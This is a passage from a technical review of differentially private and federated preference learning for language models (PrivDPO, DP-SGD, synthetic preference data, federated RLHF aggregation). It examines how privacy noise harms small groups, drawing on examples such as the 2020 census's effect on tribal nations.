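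The developer can still recover the overall pattern because it knows how often the devices flip. If 90% of a group prefers response B, about 68% of the reports will favour B at an epsilon of 1. Turning the calculation round gives an estimate of the original 90%, but a noisier one. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, show that flipping reduces the effective number of comparisons from $n$ to:

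$$n_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}\right)^2 n$$

| Epsilon | Choices reported truthfully | What 10,000 comparisons are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 600 |
| 1 | 73% | 2,140 |
| 2 | 88% | 5,800 |
| 4 | 98% | 9,290 |

Wu and colleagues also prove that no method with this kind of privacy can do better in general, except by logarithmic factors. Some earlier research had suggested that getting near this limit would require specially designed loss functions. Weng, He and Zhou (2026) prove in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that the ordinary likelihood is enough if it accounts for the known flipping rate.

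They also examine what happens when some labels are false, for instance because outsiders pretended to belong to the group. If the false answers go through the flipping device like everyone else's, the error they cause is proportional to their share. If someone inserts them after the flipping, the bound on the error is $(e^{\varepsilon}+1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ times as large, or about four times at an epsilon of 0.5. A developer who uses randomised response therefore needs to ensure that nobody can bypass the device.

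Flipping individual labels gives weak protection to someone who answers many questions. In the earlier example, 90% of a group making up 0.1% of people preferred a response that 30% of everyone else preferred. From true answers, an observer would need about nine such questions to conclude that a typical member is as likely as not to belong to the group. Flipping labels at an epsilon of 1 raises that number to about 44, but a rater could easily answer more than that in a few days.

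### PrivDPO

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrivDPO, a method that builds protection for labels into DPO training. It assumes an attacker who knows the prompt and both responses and wants to find out which response the rater preferred.

In DPO, reversing the label on a comparison reverses the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters and changes the strength of the push, but the two possible pushes lie on the same line. Noise in any other direction would therefore be wasted. Let $\psi$ be the strength of the normal push, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. PrivDPO replaces it with a random value:

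$$\tilde{\psi} = \begin{cases} \psi + \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1} \\[2ex] \psi - 1 - \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\psi = 0.5$ and an epsilon of 1, the push has a strength of about 1.08 and goes in the right direction 73% of the time and the wrong direction 27% of the time, so its average is still 0.5. If the rater had chosen the other response, the same two pushes would be possible with their probabilities swapped, so seeing one of them doesn't show for certain which response the rater chose. Over many comparisons, most of the randomness cancels out.

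Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO on HH-RLHF with three small language models. The table shows the share of test comparisons in which the trained model ranked the preferred response higher. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | No privacy | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 64.8% | 63.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 66.2% | 64.9% | 61.1% |

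At an epsilon of 1, two of the models lost little more than one percentage point of accuracy, about the usual variation between training runs. At 0.5, the loss was five to six points, between a third and nearly half of the models' lead over random guessing. Flipping the labels and then training as usual did worse, scoring 60.3% on Qwen at an epsilon of 1, for example.

That baseline made no correction for the flips, however. Let $\ell$ be the ordinary DPO loss and suppose the developer trains on flipped labels with this corrected loss:

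$$\frac{\alpha \, \ell(\text{reported choice}) - (1-\alpha) \, \ell(\text{opposite choice})}{2\alpha - 1}$$

Its gradient gives exactly the two pushes that PrivDPO uses, with the same probabilities. Training on choices that raters' devices flip before anyone sees them should therefore reach the accuracy in the table too. Local flipping also has an advantage when the developer trains on the data more than once, because a choice that the device has flipped once stays protected however often it is used. PrivDPO draws new random numbers on each pass through the data, so two passes double the epsilon.

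Developers often prepare a model for DPO by training it on the preferred responses alone, which reveals the labels before private training begins. Jiang and colleagues also prevented this leak by training on the preferred and rejected responses equally.

They say that PrivDPO is not sufficient when the prompts are sensitive. But they treat the prompts in dialogue datasets like HH-RLHF as known to an attacker, while Cho and Sun treat the same dataset as possibly containing private health, legal and financial details. For a small population, Cho and Sun's assumption is safer unless the developer wrote the prompts itself.

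### Adding noise to whole records

Protecting a whole record takes more noise, because changing the text can push the model's parameters in any direction. The standard method is noisy gradient training, known as DP-SGD. It repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random batch of comparisons.
2. For each comparison separately, compute the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change it would make to the parameters.
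3. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit $C$ to length $C$. This is called clipping.
4. Average the gradients and add random noise in proportion to $C$.
5. Update the parameters and add the privacy used to a running total.

Clipping limits how much any one comparison can change the model, and the added noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. Both can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

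The method works badly when applied directly to DPO. Jiang and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with an epsilon of 16, which guarantees almost no privacy, and accuracy still fell from about 64% to 55%. Training took six times as long. It also needed more than 80 gigabytes of memory on each processor, because the method computes a separate gradient for every comparison.

Cho and Sun's solution is to apply differential privacy only to the reward model. They froze Gemma-2B-IT, a small model from Google, and trained a single new layer on top to predict rewards. That layer has 2,049 adjustable numbers, compared with 102,400 in the private versions of DPO and RLHF they tested against it, so the noise disturbs far fewer numbers. The original model then writes several answers to each prompt, and the private reward model picks the best. This second stage causes no further privacy loss because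 it doesn't use the comparisons.

The private reward model correctly ranked 58.9% of 8,000 test comparisons from HH-RLHF at an epsilon of 0.5, 59.4% at 1 and 59.7% at 2. Private DPO and private RLHF scored between 52% and 53%. The gap may be partly due to the scoring, because Cho and Sun judged those two methods by the total probability the model gave each response, without subtracting the starting model's, although DPO trains the difference between the two. All three methods were private, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost to privacy. Accuracy barely improved as epsilon rose, and Cho and Sun conclude that the frozen model limited it more than the noise did.

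The method also did worse than private DPO with little data in one simulation. With 100 comparisons and a weak penalty for departing from the starting model, its shortfall from the best possible result was nearly twice as large (0.323 against 0.176). With 1,000 comparisons, it did slightly better than private DPO.

Choosing among ready-made answers also works only if a good one is among them. When Cho and Sun ran the dialogue about the company founder, the original model invented phone numbers. With two or four answers to choose from, the private system returned an invented number too, and it refused only when it had eight. A small group would have the same problem if the original model rarely wrote the answers the group prefers.

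### Replacing the records with synthetic ones

Gao and Yang use private data to produce an artificial preference dataset that a developer can train on in any way. Their method, DPPrefSyn, also protects whole records. It represents each comparison by the numerical difference between its two responses, reduces this to a few important dimensions, and sorts the comparisons into clusters with similar preferences. It trains a small reward model for each cluster. Differential privacy covers every step, and the steps share a single privacy budget.

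To make a new comparison, the method has a language model write several answers to a public prompt. It then picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely to be picked, and uses that cluster's reward model to score the answers. The highest-scoring answer is labeled preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected. The resulting comparison contains none of the private text.

Gao and Yang used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B on synthetic data made from HH-RLHF at an epsilon of 2. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model won 56.5% of comparisons, compared with 37.0% for one trained on the real data. The synthetic data probably did better because its newly written answers were better than those in HH-RLHF, which came from Anthropic's early assistants, since privacy can't have improved the preferences themselves. The result is good evidence that synthetic data can produce a useful model, but it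 doesn't measure how faithfully the data preserves what the original raters wanted.

Synthetic data would suit a developer who has to delete the originals, as Article 4a of the AI Act requires. The private reward models could rank answers from a later language model without anyone asking the same patients again. But DPPrefSyn discards clusters with too few comparisons, because its privacy guarantee depends on a minimum size. A small group with unusual preferences would either have its cluster discarded or be absorbed into a larger one. Even a group that kept its cluster would appear only in proportion to its size, and public prompts would rarely include the questions its members ask.

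The accuracy and win rates reported on HH-RLHF for PrivDPO, DPPrefSyn and the private reward model are averages over everyone. The dataset contains dialogues and choices but doesn't record who made them, so the results can't be broken down by group. A method could match non-private training on this test while losing most of what a small group contributed.

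## What does differential privacy cost a small group?

The noise that hides one person's answer is as large in a group of 50 as in a group of 50,000. It hardly changes the large group's result but can be bigger than the small group's. A small group therefore loses more accuracy for the same epsilon, though how much more depends on who adds the noise and how many questions the group answers.

### One yes-or-no question

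Suppose a developer asks people with a rare illness whether an assistant should ever bring up a user's diagnosis unprompted, and protects each answer at an epsilon of 1. With randomised response, each member's device reports the true answer 73% of the time. If a share $q$ of the reports say yes, the developer estimates the true share as:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - 0.27}{0.46}$$

Dividing by 0.46 more than doubles any sampling error in $q$. For 50 people, the 95% margin of error grows from 14 percentage points to 30, as if only 11 of them had answered.

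The error is much smaller if the members trust someone, such as a patient organisation, to hold their true answers. That party counts the yeses, adds one random number and publishes the total. The random number is usually Laplace noise, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$. One person can change the count by at most one, so at an epsilon of 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, whatever the size of the group.

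| People | Margin of error without privacy | Margin with randomised response | Standard deviation of a trusted party's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 points | 95 points | 28 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 30 points | 2.8 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 9.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 5,000 | 1.4 points | 3 points | 0.03 points |

The noise in the last column adds to the ordinary sampling error. For 50 people, the combined margin is about 15 points, so noise from a trusted party widens the margin by only about one point, whereas randomised response widens it by 16.

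Even when a trusted party adds the noise, it can reverse the majority in a group of five. This happens about 30% of the time if the group splits three to two, and 4% of the time if all five agree. No method could avoid this kind of error entirely, because each answer makes up a fifth of the result and an exact result would reveal a good deal about each person.

### Twenty questions

A developer will usually want to ask more than one question. If an epsilon of 1 has to cover all of a member's answers, the simplest method is to divide it equally, which leaves 0.05 for each of 20 questions. The noise the trusted party adds to each question's count then has a standard deviation of 28 people. That is 0.6 percentage points in a group of 5,000 but 57 in a group of 50, where the noise reverses the result on about one question in seven even when all 50 members agree.

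Gaussian noise accumulates more slowly over many questions, but the standard formula still gives a margin of about 43 points for the group of 50, with a delta of one in 100,000. Tighter calculations reduce this somewhat. Randomised response is too imprecise to be useful here, since at an epsilon of 0.05 per question even a group of 5,000 would have a margin of 55 points.

Protecting each answer separately at an epsilon of 1 would keep the noise small, but the total epsilon would be 20 for a member who answered all 20 questions.

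### Why private training can hurt rare groups more

Training a model on private data raises a similar problem, because each update has to hide every individual example. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed this with a program that recognises handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Without privacy, the program recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With noisy gradient training at an epsilon of about 6, it still recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s.

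A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. The program kept getting them wrong, so their gradients stayed more than 100 times larger than the clipping limit. Clipping cut them to the limit, which was about the size of the noise. With only clipping or only noise, accuracy on 8s was 93%, so most of the damage came from combining them. Longer training didn't close the gap. When the data had only 50 images of 8s, the program could not learn to recognise them at any epsilon below 10.

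Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested language, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private models judged the tone of the standard American English tweets almost perfectly but lost far more accuracy on the African-American English ones. This is weak evidence about ordinary text, because the researchers took the labels from emojis and added a telltale emoji to 90% of the tweets to speed up training. Their test on Reddit posts is more suggestive. A private model predicted the next word about as accurately overall as an ordinary one, but it relied more on very common words, a change that a developer looking only at overall accuracy would have missed.

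Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the digit experiment. This time accuracy on 8s fell by 68 points, from 93% to 25%, while accuracy on 2s fell by seven points. The data and the amount of noise were much the same, but they used a lower learning rate, so how much accuracy a rare group loses probably depends a good deal on how the developer tunes the training.

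They did not find that minorities always lose more. On two census-type datasets used to predict income, the results were:

| Dataset | Men | Women | Accuracy lost by men | Accuracy lost by women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US) | 30,527 | 14,695 | 7 points | 3 points |
| Dutch census | 30,273 | 30,147 | 15 points | 5 points |
| Dutch census, with fewer women | 30,000 | 10,000 | 9 points | 24 points |

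Men lost more in the American data although they were the majority, and in the Dutch data when the two groups were equal. Women lost more only after the researchers reduced them to a quarter of the Dutch records. Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound on the error in a group's average gradient. In a simplified version of the training with Laplace noise, a group with $b_k$ examples in a batch has an expected error of at most:

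$$\frac{1}{b_k} \cdot \frac{C}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{b_k} \sum_i \max(0, |g_i| - C)$$

The noise does more harm to a group with fewer examples to spread it over. Clipping shortens gradients $g_i$ that exceed the limit $C$, which mostly hurts groups whose examples the model fits badly. Men in the census data had the problem with clipping but not the one with noise. A small population with unusual preferences is likely to be harmed by both.

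### A theorem about rare groups

These experiments don't show whether a better training method could avoid the loss. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, proved that under certain conditions no method can. They consider data with a few common subpopulations and many rare ones, each with its own correct label. A private algorithm can't depend much on any one record, so it can't depend much on a handful of records either. If a subpopulation appears only a few times, the algorithm must produce nearly the same model whatever label those records have.

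The paper's bound applies to subpopulations that appear fewer than about $0.69/\varepsilon$ times, provided delta is small enough. At an epsilon of 0.1, that means fewer than six times. If two labels are equally likely, any private algorithm will get such a subpopulation wrong at least a sixth of the time. Simple methods do much worse. One in the paper flips 47.5% of the labels, which gives an epsilon of 0.1, and then takes a majority vote within each subpopulation. With 6,000 examples the vote is almost always right, but with five it is wrong about 45% of the time.

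Another of their theorems covers epsilons up to 1.11 and private algorithms that make no mistakes on any subpopulation appearing more than once. For some datasets, such an algorithm has an overall error below 2.5%, but its accuracy is at least 50 percentage points lower on the rare subpopulations than overall. The gap can close under very strict privacy, but only because the algorithm then performs poorly on the common groups too.

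The proof assumes that what the algorithm learns about one subpopulation gives it no information about another. This assumption fits an Indigenous nation's rules about sacred knowledge better than a preference for shorter answers, which many other people share. Sanyal and colleagues also found that size alone doesn't determine which subpopulations lose accuracy. They divided a collection of celebrity photographs into small subpopulations in two ways, with similar sizes in each. Private training greatly widened the accuracy gap under one division but not the other.

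Private training on preference comparisons probably has the same weakness, but the 2026 tests can't confirm this because they reported only averages. The older experiments used much smaller models and simpler tasks, so the exact losses they measured aren't reliable estimates for a modern chat assistant.

Differential privacy also conflicts directly with the training methods that favour small groups. If each comparison from a 0.1% group has a weight of 500, as in the earlier example, hiding it takes 500 times as much noise, and the noise affects everyone. Xu and colleagues tried a private form of reweighting on the digits. It equalised the losses at 15 points, which was much less than before for the 8s but twice as much for the 2s.

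### The 2020 census and tribal nations

The best-documented case of differential privacy affecting small populations is the 2020 US census. The census counts people instead of learning their preferences, but tribes often know how many members live on their land, so they can see when a published figure is wrong.

The Census Bureau used to protect its tables by swapping some households' records between areas. It adopted differential privacy after simulating an attack on its 2010 tables. The simulation suggested that someone could combine the tables with commercial data to identify the race or ethnicity of about 17% of the population. Critics have argued that chance may account for much of this result.

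In 2019 the Bureau applied an early version of the new method to the 2010 census so that users could compare the results with the published figures. The National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2020), the proceedings of a workshop on the test, includes a comparison for Native American reservations by the consultant Norman DeWeaver. On reservations with fewer than 500 residents who identified only as American Indian or Alaska Native, the count of these residents changed by a median of 52%, compared with 4% on larger reservations.

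Many of the changes were reductions, although random noise should push counts up as often as down. Matthew Berman of the University of Alaska Anchorage attributed this to a later step in which the algorithm made the figures consistent. The number of Native residents could not exceed the total population, so in a village where nearly everyone was Native, the Native count could rise only slightly. The algorithm also put 10 to 20 people in some Alaskan places that had been uninhabited for years, because it kept the number of houses fixed and had to assign residents to them. Such errors can cost tribes money, since the federal government uses census counts to divide housing and transport funds among them.

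The Bureau responded by handling tribal areas separately in its geographical hierarchy and by adding less noise. It raised epsilon for the tables about people in the redistricting file from 4 in the 2019 test to 17 in the published version. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) doubted that the chosen settings gave much protection, and noted that nobody outside the Bureau was known to have identified anyone from the older, swapped tables.

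Even the later settings left large errors in some places. Gregg, Trostle and Liebler (2023), in *New 2020 Census Rules Make It Harder to Navigate Native American Data*, examined a 2023 version of the test data. The average error was close to zero except in the smallest areas, but the settings would have lowered the Native count by as much as 29% in some tribal areas with 100 to 500 Native residents. A planner who saw such a fall in the 2020 figures could not tell whether people had left or the privacy protection had changed the count.

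Tribes also lost detail through new population thresholds. In 2010, a tribe with at least 100 people in an area received its total there and a breakdown into 104 age categories for each sex. Under the 2020 rules, a tribe with fewer than 500 people nationally receives only a national total. Within a tribal area, a tribe needs at least 1,000 people to receive any age data. The 394 people who named the Prairie Island Indian Community in 2010 had 209 published figures about them, and under the new rules they would have had one. Gregg and colleagues calculated that about 40% of tribal groups would have lost all their age data at the national level, as would over 80% of tribal groups counted within particular tribal areas.

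The Census Bureau's *Data Quality for Detailed Race and Ethnicity Groups* defends the new tables. The noise typically gives a group's count a 95% margin of error of three people for the nation or a state, and 11 for a tribal area. The tables also count groups with fewer than 100 people nationally, which had no figures in 2010, and list Sikhs separately instead of merging them with Asian Indians. The Bureau withheld 99% of the possible totals for tribal areas, but says nearly all of these were for groups with no members there.

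This is a good defence of the totals for groups of several hundred people. A margin of 11 is about 1% of a group of 900, but half of 22, the smallest count published for a tribal area. The defence doesn't address the complaint about age data, though the Bureau's reason for cutting that data is clear, because privacy loss adds up with each figure published. The 208 age figures for Prairie Island's 394 people averaged fewer than two people each, so a margin of three on every figure would have made them almost meaningless.

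In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned adding noise to its published statistics. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) criticises the department for overriding its statisticians without consulting the public. According to a post on Scott Aaronson's blog, the ban covers both differential privacy and swapping, the Bureau's old method. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) explains that the Bureau must now "coarsen" its data, or suppress figures if there is no other way to protect confidentiality.

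Nobody yet knows how the Bureau will apply the order to tribes. But coarsening usually means merging a small group with a larger one, and suppression means leaving it out. Small groups already drop out of preference data in both of these ways. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that many data experts say the ban makes it harder to publish useful figures about small populations while keeping people anonymous. A developer who gives up on noise must also choose between merging a small group and leaving it out, unless the group's members agree to less privacy.

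### Can a developer reduce the cost?

One option is to adjust the training so that it clips each group differently. Xu and colleagues give a group a higher clipping limit if more of its gradients are too long:

$$C_k = C_0 \left(1 + \frac{m_k / b_k}{m / b}\right)$$

Here $m_k/b_k$ is the share of the group's examples with gradients above the base limit $C_0$, and $m/b$ is the share for the whole batch. Adjusting the limit for each group reduced the loss on the rare 8s from 68 points to four, and on the 2s from seven to three. In the Dutch data with fewer women, the women's loss fell from 24 points to four. Raising the limit for everyone also helped the 8s, but they still lost 11 points, while the 2s lost less than two.

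Group-aware clipping helps the small group but gives it only the minimum protection that the stated epsilon requires. People in groups with lower clipping limits get more protection, because the noise has to match the highest limit. The developer also needs to know who belongs to the small group. In addition, the method adds noise to its count of each group's members. In the digit test, this noise had a standard deviation of 8, although a batch contained only two or three examples of the digit 8. A group supplying 0.1% of the data would appear about once in every four batches of that size, so noise would largely determine its clipping limit. Group-aware clipping looks useful for minorities of a few per cent, but the evidence for much smaller ones is poor.

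Another option is to start from a model trained on public data, as Cho and Sun did, so that there is less to learn from private records. But public data didn't remove the inequality in a 2019 experiment. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov started from an image model trained on public photographs, then trained it to classify faces by gender using 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. The private version still lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces. Today's language models are far better starting points, and they may already be able to interpret a question about gender transition or Parkinson's disease. But they may still be unable to predict which answer the group prefers, and their public training may have trained them to give the majority's preferred answer instead.

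Members can also agree to a larger epsilon. For 50 people answering one question by randomised response, the margin of error falls from 30 points at an epsilon of 1 to 18 at 2 and 14 at 4. An epsilon of 4 gives up a lot of privacy, since someone who was 50% sure of a member's answer could become 98% sure. That may be reasonable for answers few people would mind revealing, such as a preference for plain language. At the 2019 census workshop, the economist Randall Akee argued that the Bureau should discuss epsilon with tribal governments, because they might value accurate data more than the privacy they would lose.

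With randomised response, each member can choose their own epsilon. If 30 of the 50 accept an epsilon of 4 and the other 20 stay at 1, the developer can weight the answers by their reliability and get a margin of error of about 17 points. But the 30 account for 87% of the weight. If the more cautious members want something different from the assistant, which is quite likely, the result will misrepresent the group. When a trusted party adds noise to a single count, everyone who takes part normally has the same epsilon, so the party has to respect the most cautious member's limit or leave that person out.

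The most dependable remedy is to ask fewer questions. If a trusted party asks 50 members five questions instead of 20, the noise on each falls from 57 points to 14, with no change in epsilon. Dividing the 20 questions among the members doesn't reduce the noise, because each question would go to only two or three people and the noise on each result would still be 57 points. Dividing them does help a larger group that uses randomised response. If each of 5,000 people answers only one of the 20 questions, the margin falls from 55 points to 13.

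A developer can also publish less from the same answers. Suppose 50 trans people read 20 draft letters to an employer and mark the ones that reveal too much. If the trusted party releases only which draft got the most objections, and not the counts, a standard method needs noise of just six points on each count to keep the total epsilon at 1.

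## Can federated learning include groups that will not hand over their data?

Some groups will refuse to send their members' answers to a developer, however much noise the developer promises to add. Federated learning offers them a way to take part while the data stays with a holder, such as a clinic, a community organisation or a member's own phone. The developer receives only changes to a model or scores for a model's answers. These changes and scores can still expose the group's members, and federated learning doesn't determine how much influence a small group gets.

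### One round of training

Suppose an organisation for people with a rare disease holds 500 comparisons made by its members, and a developer wants a reward model that reflects them. One round of training has five steps:

1. The developer's server sends the current reward model to every holder.
2. Each holder trains its copy on its own comparisons.
3. Each holder returns the resulting change in the model's parameters, called an update.
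4. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model.
5. The server sends out the new model, and the next round begins.

One form of federated RLHF leaves out the local training. The server generates answers with its language model and sends them to the holders, and each holder scores them with its own reward model. The server combines the scores into a single reward and trains the language model on it.

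In federated learning, a small group can have much more influence on the model if one organisation holds its members' data than if each member holds their own. If 100,000 people take part through their phones, about 100 of the phones belong to members of a 0.1% group. The server can't tell which ones, and the members' updates have as little effect as their comparisons would have in a pooled dataset. If a patient organisation collects the members' comparisons and joins nine other organisations, it supplies one update in ten, and the server can check how well the model suits the group. But the members then have to trust the organisation with their data.

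### How the server combines updates

The usual rule weights each holder by the size of its dataset:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} \, \theta_g$$

Here $\theta_g$ is the model that holder $g$ has trained, $n_g$ is the number of its comparisons and $n$ is the total. If every holder takes one training step on all its data, the combined model is the same as one trained for a single step on the pooled data. Weighting by size therefore favours the majority as much as pooling does. A patient organisation with 500 of 500,000 comparisons has 0.1% of the influence either way.

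*PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) used this rule to train a small network that predicts how a group will answer a survey question, given a few of the group's other answers. Each data holder was a group of respondents to the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. The researchers trained the network on 60% of the groups and tested it on the rest. It matched the test groups' answers about 4% better than a network trained on pooled data, and its accuracy was about as even across groups as the pooled network's.

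They also report that federated training was 46% faster, since it took 634 rounds while pooled training took 1,180 passes through the data. But each round included six local passes, so the holders made about 3,800 passes each, over three times as many. The extra training may also explain the better score. The network could also make predictions for groups that had taken no part in training, which is more useful for a small population. An organisation with only a few answers could run the network locally without contributing an update.

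### Averaging, minimum and adaptive weighting

When holders return scores, the server can combine them using a rule that ignores group size. In this invented example, three groups score three possible answers from 0 to 1, and the last three columns show the combined reward under each rule.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.70** | 0.30 | 0.169 |
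| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.174 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.45 | **0.185** |

Averaging favours A, although the third group dislikes it. The minimum rule uses only the lowest score, much like the worst-group objective described earlier, and favours B, which no group likes very much. Adaptive weighting favours C, which the third group likes only slightly less than B and the other two like far more.

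The adaptive column uses the formula from Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki's *APPA* (2026):

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}} \qquad R = \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big)$$

Here $h_g$ is a running average of the group's past scores, $r_g$ is its score for the current answer, $N$ is the number of groups and $R$ is the combined reward. In the example, the groups' past scores average 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so their weights are 9%, 24% and 67%. The server returns to plain averaging once the groups' scores are nearly equal.

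### Does adaptive weighting help the worst-served group?

An earlier study by the same team, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki's *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (2025), compared these three rules and a fourth that counts only the highest score. It used the small language model Gemma-2-2B and 2,554 Pew survey questions, and treated each country as a holder. The model had to predict what share of a group would choose each answer, or rank the answers by popularity.

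This study gives little reason to think that adaptive weighting helps the worst-served group. With the reward that worked best for ranking, adaptive weighting had an average score of 0.61 across countries, compared with 0.58 for averaging. But the worst-served country scored 0.45 under adaptive weighting and 0.47 under averaging. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the worst-group score, which contradicts its table. In one version of the prediction task, averaging, minimum and adaptive weighting all had the same average error.

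*APPA* has better results. It tested three models with up to 3 billion parameters on the Pew questions and on OpinionQA, a collection of US survey answers divided by traits such as religion, income and party. The table shows the worst-served group's score on the ranking task, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Model and groups | Original model | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, countries | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
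| Llama, countries | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Qwen, countries | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| Gemma, US groups | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| Llama, US groups | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| Qwen, US groups | 0.218 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The improvement of up to 28% over averaging that Srewa and colleagues report comes from the first row. In that case, training with averaging made Gemma worse for the group than the original model, and adaptive weighting beat the original by only 6%. Among the US groups, the minimum rule did slightly better than adaptive weighting for two of the three models. On the prediction task, adaptive weighting raised the worst group's score by 2% to 4% over averaging for Gemma and Llama.

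These are reasonable grounds for preferring adaptive weighting to averaging when a few large groups disagree, but much weaker grounds for expecting it to help a small population, because the researchers built every group from existing survey answers. No community ran a holder, and nobody from any group judged the finished model. The US groups included men, Protestants and Republicans. After adaptive training, Gemma served men worst of the eight groups whose scores the paper plots.

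The final test is also weak because *APPA* used the *PluralLLM* network's predictions as the groups' preferences in both training and testing. If the network misjudged a group, the language model would learn the mistake and then score well for repeating it. The tasks were all multiple-choice, so a better score means a closer match to predicted survey answers. It doesn't show whether a trans user, for example, would prefer the model's draft of a letter.

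### How a small group can still lose influence

When a rule counts each data holder equally, the result depends on who qualifies as a holder. Under averaging, a disease with ten patient organisations gets ten times the weight of a disease with one. Someone who registers a false organisation gets as much influence as a real community.

*Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) describes FedBiscuit, which clusters data holders by similarity, trains a reward model for each cluster and has the reward models vote on which of two responses is better. A small group with its own cluster could still lose every vote on which it differed from the others.

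Protection against sabotage can exclude a small group too. A dishonest holder can send false updates to damage the shared model, so servers often check for statistical outliers. *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection agency, recommends such checks. It also describes systems that give more weight to holders whose data resembles everyone else's. An honest organisation whose members have unusual preferences could look like an attacker, and the server can't inspect the comparisons to find out.

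A group can avoid these contests by keeping a version of the model for itself. The study of federated strategies found that averaging the holders' models gave a good starting point for further personalised training. A patient organisation could download the shared model, train it on its members' comparisons and offer them the result, without sending anything back. This would suit preferences that matter only to members, but it would not stop an employer's assistant from revealing a trans worker's history, because the employer would be using the ordinary version.

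### What updates and scores reveal

An update can disclose a preference even if the comparison behind it never leaves the holder. Cho and Sun's reward model is a simple case, because only its last layer changes in training. The frozen part turns each response into a list of about 2,000 numbers, $h$. After one comparison, the update is:

$$\Delta w = \eta \, \psi \, \big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)$$

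Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, and $\psi$, as before, is the strength of the push, which is always positive. If the developer wrote both responses, it can calculate the difference between them and tell from the direction of the update which one the member preferred. Jiang and colleagues showed that DPO updates reveal the choice in the same way.

Combining several comparisons in one update may not hide the individual choices. An update from 50 comparisons is a sum of 50 terms, one for each comparison. A developer who knows the 50 pairs has about 2,000 equations and only 50 unknowns, so after a single training step they can usually work out every choice. Several local steps make the calculation harder but don't guarantee privacy.

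Recovering text that the server has never seen is harder. *SoK* (2025), a review of ways to collect less data for machine learning, reports that a curious server can extract complete training examples from one user's update. The EDPS report describes such reconstruction as complicated and likely to work for only a fraction of the data. A small holder is probably more exposed than a large one, because each record makes up more of its update. There is little direct evidence for preference learning. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) examined leakage from federated fine-tuning but did not test RLHF or DPO, and Srewa and colleagues did not try to attack their own system in any of their three studies.

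Returning scores avoids sending an update, but a phone that scores answers by its owner's preferences effectively hands over the owner's ratings. Scores from an organisation reveal less about each member, but they can still reveal something the group wants to keep private. If a server can submit any number of answers about a ceremony for an Indigenous nation to score, the scores could reveal which details the nation considers restricted. The nation would need to limit which questions it accepts.

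### Secure aggregation needs other holders

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. In a common version, each pair of holders agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose three clinics have the values 4, 7 and 1. The first and second share the number 50, the first and third share 20, and the second and third share 30.

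| Clinic | True value | Calculation | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 + 50 + 20 | 74 |
| Second | 7 | 7 − 50 + 30 | −13 |
| Third | 1 | 1 − 20 − 30 | −49 |
| Total | 12 | | 12 |

The secret numbers cancel in the sum, so the server gets the right total but can't tell what any clinic contributed. With real updates, the holders mask every parameter this way.

The protection depends on having enough holders. With only two, each can subtract its own value from the total and find the other's. The protection also fails for any part of a model that only one holder changes. *Privacy-Preserving Personalization in Education* (2025) points out this problem in a system that keeps separate parameters for each student. A reward model with separate weights for each group, like the one in SharedRep-RLHF, would have the same problem if one organisation represented the whole group.

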